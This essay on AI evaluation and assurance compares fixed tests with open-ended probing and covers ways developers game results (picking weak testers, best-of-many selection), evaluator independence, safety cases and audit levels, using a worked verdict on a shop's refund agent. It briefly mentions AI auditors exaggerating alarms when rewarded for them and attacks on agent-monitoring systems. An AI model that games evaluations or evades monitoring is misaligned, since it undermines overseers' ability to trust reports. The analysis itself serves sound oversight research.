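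If a reviewer gives credit for a clean report from a probing exercise, a company with a faulty system does best by hiring weak testers. If a strong team would find the fault nine times in ten and a weak team twice in ten, choosing the weak team raises the chance of a clean report from 10 to 80 per cent. Giving a strong team less time or access could have a similar effect. The company could also hire five strong teams and show the reviewer only the most favourable report. If the teams' misses are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one report will be clean.

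Paying testers for each finding encourages them to report trivial ones. The online shop's tester got three wrongful refunds with the same trick, and could report them as three findings or one. A less scrupulous tester could spend the day reporting clumsy apologies and wrong opening hours, or could exaggerate, as Rosu and Wang's AI auditors did when they were rewarded for raising alarm. If the reviewer instead marks the company down for each finding, the company will want its testers to merge findings or stop early.

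When only fixed tests count, developers train for them. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 showed that such training can improve behaviour on the tests while hardly changing it elsewhere. Developers can also get a higher score without extra training, by testing many versions and picking the one that scores best. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models take a noisy test, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, but someone reading the leaderboard couldn't tell how much of the winner's lead was luck. Chatbot Arena isn't a fixed-protocol test, because visitors write their own prompts, but developers can pick the best of many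 versions in the same way on any test that produces a score.

The rewards for passing an AI assurance check are becoming more valuable. A Connecticut law passed in May 2026 lets companies obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases if their AI systems pass a voluntary check, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

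### Who gains from fixed protocols

With a fixed protocol, developers know roughly what a test will cost and what kinds of result it can produce, and they can advertise a good score. Open-ended probing is different because its findings are harder to predict. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers may worry about outsiders uncovering improprieties that could harm their reputation or create legal risks. Developers benefit from finding faults before their customers do, but they can do this by probing privately and keeping the results to themselves.

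An evaluator who has written a fixed test can sell it to many clients, have software do most of the work and answer complaints by pointing to the agreed procedure. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a lucrative evaluation market could reduce the work to streamlined checklists. But some evaluators also stand to gain from standards for red teaming. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a group of experts ranked specifications for top-tier red teaming second among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and helped design the interviews and workshop behind the ranking. They disclosed that Irregular could profit from the recommendations, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. The ranking may well be right, but it would be more persuasive if it came from people with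 no financial interest in the result.

Regulators have to treat companies alike and defend their decisions in court. Both are easier with a score and a published threshold than with a tester's account of a hunch. A small regulator can also check a score faster than it can read forty transcripts.

These reasons are mostly good, and comparability is valuable. But because all three groups favor standardized tests, probing will probably get less time and money than it deserves unless the rules call for it, as the EU's code does.

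### How independent the evaluators are

Evaluators often work for the companies they evaluate, or at least at their invitation. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. But when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of the account, so readers can allow for it, but they can't tell from the disclosure whether OpenAI changed anything.

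In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, says that AI companies shouldn't own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, do significant other business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings. It also says that evaluators should keep full editorial control. Individual organisations have their own rules too. Apollo Research, for instance, takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

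In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that such rules go far enough, because the forum's members share funders and staff with one another and with the industry. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the organisations he examines, used to advise OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he adds that the forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard can't deal with future access. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody offers any money.

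Such ties don't prove that anyone softened a finding. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. So an invited evaluator can report serious problems, though it helps if the company wants to hear about them.

An evaluator's dependence on the client is more dangerous in probing than in fixed testing. To flatter a client on a fixed test, an evaluator has to change the settings or the scoring, and the change would appear in the log. An evaluator who is probing only has to leave a promising lead alone. Stronger protection would therefore help most where testers have the most freedom. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a common fund and that a separate administrator choose the evaluator. From 2028, Illinois law requires large AI developers to have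 yearly audits by people who are financially independent of them, but each developer still hires its own auditor.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones, each with its own support. This makes it a natural way to combine open-ended probing and standardized testing, because each has to support only the claims it is suited to.

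| Claim about the shop's agent | What could support it | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It handles most ordinary requests correctly | A random sample of ordinary requests | The same sample |
| It can't pay a refund on a forged record | Inspection of a refund tool that checks the shop's own records | One reproduced payment |
| The latest repair works | Forgeries the engineers haven't seen, then fresh probing | A forgery that still works |
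| No serious fault remains | Nothing that testing alone can supply | One reproduced serious fault |

Claims that a system *can't* do something need the most care. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. The shop can avoid this problem for refunds by putting the rule in ordinary software, which an engineer can read, but a developer that claims its model can't help with a biological weapon has no such software for an engineer to check.

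Someone outside the company has to check the argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, calls this a holistic review. The reviewer looks for unstated assumptions, selective use of data and the mistake of treating a failure to find problems as evidence that there are none. But a reviewer who only reads documents sees how the safeguards are meant to work, and is unlikely to discover a new way round them.

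The easiest way to game a safety case is to choose convenient claims. The shop could prove beyond reasonable doubt that its agent ignores forged chats and never mention forged courier receipts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims, which makes it harder for developers to be vague. The check would be weaker if developers also chose which claims to make. Open-ended probing helps because a tester can look for missing claims. The shop's tester found one by accident.

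Kalkar and colleagues add two rules that would help. Evaluators should record a plan before testing and report planned findings separately from exploratory ones. They should also be free to conclude that the evidence is insufficient. If "pass" and "fail" are the only options, a company can withhold records that might show a failure and hope for a pass.

Developers have begun to use parts of this approach. METR has reviewed Anthropic's written assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage, which is at least similar to a safety case. OpenAI has written that the most useful evaluation reports identify the claim the set-up was designed to test. A full safety case that has separate places for fixed and exploratory evidence, and lets an outsider add claims, still seems to be mostly a proposal.

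### Levels of assurance

A verdict can also state how thoroughly the auditors investigated. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading developers.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Some of the work | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Private test sets and limited red teaming | Abilities that take skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
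| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Reruns of some of the company's own tests, and extensive red teaming | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Constant monitoring, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Unannounced inspections, and red teams that attack the checking tools | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

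The proposal calls for a standard audit process, with criteria set beforehand and enough documentation for another auditor to reproduce the work. It also defends "flexible, minimally structured red-teaming efforts" as essential for finding what structured methods miss, and says auditors should be able to change the scope as they learn. Auditors can largely reconcile these demands by standardising the scope, access, logs and report while leaving the tester free to choose the next message. The process would closely resemble Jonathan Bach's sessions. The demand for reproducibility is still hard to apply to a search that found nothing.

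A larger weakness is that the levels mostly describe time and access. Two teams could carry out AAL-2 audits with the same documents and the same number of weeks, and a reader who sees only the level couldn't tell if one team was twice as likely to find a serious fault.

The levels can also discourage deeper audits. A deeper audit usually finds more problems, so a company that pays for AAL-2 may end up with a longer list than a rival that stopped at AAL-1. Unless readers give credit for the level itself, the AAL-2 audit will hurt the company's reputation. The company might then be tempted to have its best-behaved product audited and keep a riskier internal model out of scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this portfolio blindness and recommends examining the company as a whole.

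A few early assessments count as AAL-1, including METR's review of the sabotage assessment. The January 2026 proposal projected that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year and described the top two levels as infeasible for the time being. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that AVERI, the institute leading the effort, planned some pilot audits but wasn't trying to become the auditor itself.

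### Confirmation and robustness

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by what they add to the developer's own work. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check the developer's tests by rerunning them, reviewing their design or examining the reasoning from results to conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they use their own methods or attack the safeguards. The Forum also describes supplementation, where outside specialists help the developer design or run its tests.

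Confirmation is good at catching mistakes. A rerun may show that the original testers made a programming error, or that a small change in wording alters the score. But confirmation can't reveal much about a risk the developer never tested for. Robustness assessments can, but their quality varies with the assessor, and the forum admits that even expert teams may miss new kinds of attack.

The forum calls some robustness work "open-ended assessment", but it means only that the assessor chooses the methods. OpenAI likewise includes METR's benchmark of software tasks in the work with outside laboratories that it describes as open-ended testing. The distinction between confirmation and robustness therefore does not match the one between fixed testing and open-ended probing, and a verdict has to state both who chose the method and whether the tester could change course.

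| | Steps fixed beforehand | Steps chosen along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's method | An outsider reruns the company's benchmark | An outsider runs the company's auditing agent from the company's starting situations |
| Outsider's method | METR runs its own software tasks | An outside red team follows its own leads |

A company that announced "independent open-ended testing" could mean either box in the bottom row. It could also commission only reruns of its own benchmarks and call the result independently verified. Supplementation raises another problem, because evaluators who help design a company's test and later confirm it are checking their own work. Kalkar and colleagues would ban evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate.

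The forum argues that confidence should rise when outsiders with different methods reach the same conclusion. That is true if their mistakes are unrelated, but evaluators who trained together and share the same views about AI risk may overlook the same things.

Developers already use both kinds of assessment, but they decide when the assessments happen and how deep they go. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

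### Credit for the quality of the search

A fairer way to reward probing is to credit the company for allowing a strong search and consider the findings separately. The reviewer would record the testers' hours, access and skill before looking at what they found. Hours and access are fairly easy to check from contracts and logs, but skill is harder.

An outside body can measure a tester's skill directly by providing several copies of a system, some with a planted fault and some without, and counting both the faults found and the false alarms. Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories, hidden in routine work where possible so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests. A tester who knows that a system contains a planted fault will probably keep looking longer than usual.

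Even a tester who finds the fault in 24 of 32 altered copies could have a true detection rate between about 57 and 89 per cent. The shop could never run 32 trials for one day of probing, but a testing firm could build a record over many clients.

An outside body should plant the faults, not the company or the tester. The company might choose obvious ones to make its testers look good, and testers who make their own already know where to look. Even an honest outside body will develop habits, and testers will learn them. A good record would then show skill at finding the faults that body plants, much as a benchmark score can show familiarity with the benchmark. So the body would need to keep inventing new kinds of faults and copy some from real incidents.

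Researchers already compare AI auditing agents by testing whether they find planted flaws, as in *AuditBench*. No comparable scheme accredits the people and firms who evaluate AI, and according to Kalkar and colleagues, the criteria and institutions for certifying evaluators do not yet exist. Such a scheme seems to be the most useful thing the field still lacks.

A verdict must also take refused access into account. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses without a good reason, while Kalkar and colleagues would allow a finding of insufficient evidence. The milder rule seems better for a small company that never kept the records, but the harsher one seems justified for a large developer that has them and won't show them.

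### Credit for reporting and repairing flaws

Most people who find faults in an AI system are not its official evaluators. A reporting channel gives them somewhere to send a finding, and a bounty pays them for it. A verdict could give the company credit for running such a channel and fixing the faults reported through it.

Outside researchers who probe models may lose access or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone a flaw affects. The shared system matters because the shop's vendor may have sold the same agent to fifty other shops. *Frontier AI Auditing* also supports legal protection for researchers who follow good practice.

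A bounty's prices determine what people look for. Suppose a tester can write up ten trivial faults a day, or find one serious fault in five days. At a flat £200 per finding, the tester earns £2,000 a day from trivial faults and £40 a day from serious ones. A serious fault would have to pay more than £10,000 to be worth looking for. Paying testers for their time avoids this problem, but then someone has to check that they used it well.

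Companies can game the channel too. They can exclude their riskiest product, pay people to keep quiet, or leave easy faults in place so they have something to repair. They can also block the exact example in a report without fixing the underlying weakness. Counting repairs would reward all of this. A better measure would be how long serious faults stay open and whether the repairs survive tests the engineers haven't seen. Kalkar and colleagues want the evaluator to retest each repair, check that it hasn't broken anything related, and keep unresolved problems visible in the record.

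Bounties are well established in software security, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both paid outsiders to find ways around some of their models' safeguards. Using the record of reports and fixes as evidence in an assurance verdict is much less developed.

### A verdict on the shop's agent

Suppose the online shop wants insurance against wrong refunds, and the insurer asks for a verdict on this claim: "Until the end of March, with these tools and instructions, the agent will pay out a wrong refund in fewer than one conversation in a thousand." The insurer chooses and pays the evaluator and the tester, so the shop can't look for more lenient ones.

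The engineers have changed the refund tool so that it pays only when the shop's own records contain an approval. The evaluator reruns the 500 ordinary prompts and the 60 conversations in which the agent should pay, and writes 40 new forgeries of four kinds that the engineers haven't seen. An independent engineer reads the refund tool's code and confirms that the agent can't write approvals into the records.

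The tester has never seen the agent, but in earlier proficiency trials on similar agents found 24 of 32 planted faults and raised no false alarms. The tester spends two 90-minute sessions on refunds and one on delivery addresses, a topic the previous tester had started and dropped. The tester finds nothing in the refund sessions. In the address session, the agent redirects another customer's parcel when given only a name and an order number, and it does so again in nine of ten replays.

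| Evidence | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | The agent handles at least 94 per cent of ordinary requests correctly | Supported: it passed 484 of 500 |
| Fixed tests | It pays at least 90 per cent of the refunds it should | Supported: it paid 59 of 60 |
| Fixed tests | It makes a wrongful refund in fewer than one ordinary conversation in a thousand | Insufficient evidence: none in 500 rules out only rates above about one in 167 |
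| Fixed tests and code inspection | It doesn't pay on forged records | Supported, mainly by the inspection; none of the 40 new forgeries worked |
| Probing | One customer can't redirect another's parcel | Refuted |
| Probing | No refund fault remains of the sort this tester usually finds | Weakly supported: a clean search is about four times as likely if there is no such fault |
| Neither | The agent behaves as well in other languages, or during the Christmas rush | Not tested |
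| Neither | No rare but serious fault remains | Beyond the reach of this much testing |

The "four times" comes from the tester's record of missing one planted fault in four. With so few trials, it could be anything from about two to nine, and the figure holds only if a real fault is as easy to find as a planted one. An insurer who had the three session reports but not the tester's record couldn't have put any number on the clean search.

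Averaging these results into one score would hide the parcel fault. The agent must not change addresses until the engineers repair the fault and someone tests the repair, but the fault isn't a reason to reject the rest of the agent's work.

The insurer's claim also remains unproved. Supporting a rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 ordinary conversations without a wrongful refund. The shop could collect these by launching the agent with a person checking every refund before it is paid and recording each one the agent would have paid wrongly. At 1,000 conversations a day, that would take three days. But an agent whose true error rate is one in 2,000 would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 conversations without an error, so the shop should plan a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

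The record also lists the forged transcript as found, repaired and retested. That should give the shop an advantage over a competitor that scored 97 per cent on the same prompts but never let anyone spend a day trying to get a refund. The verdict expires at the end of March, or as soon as the shop changes the model, the instructions or the tools.
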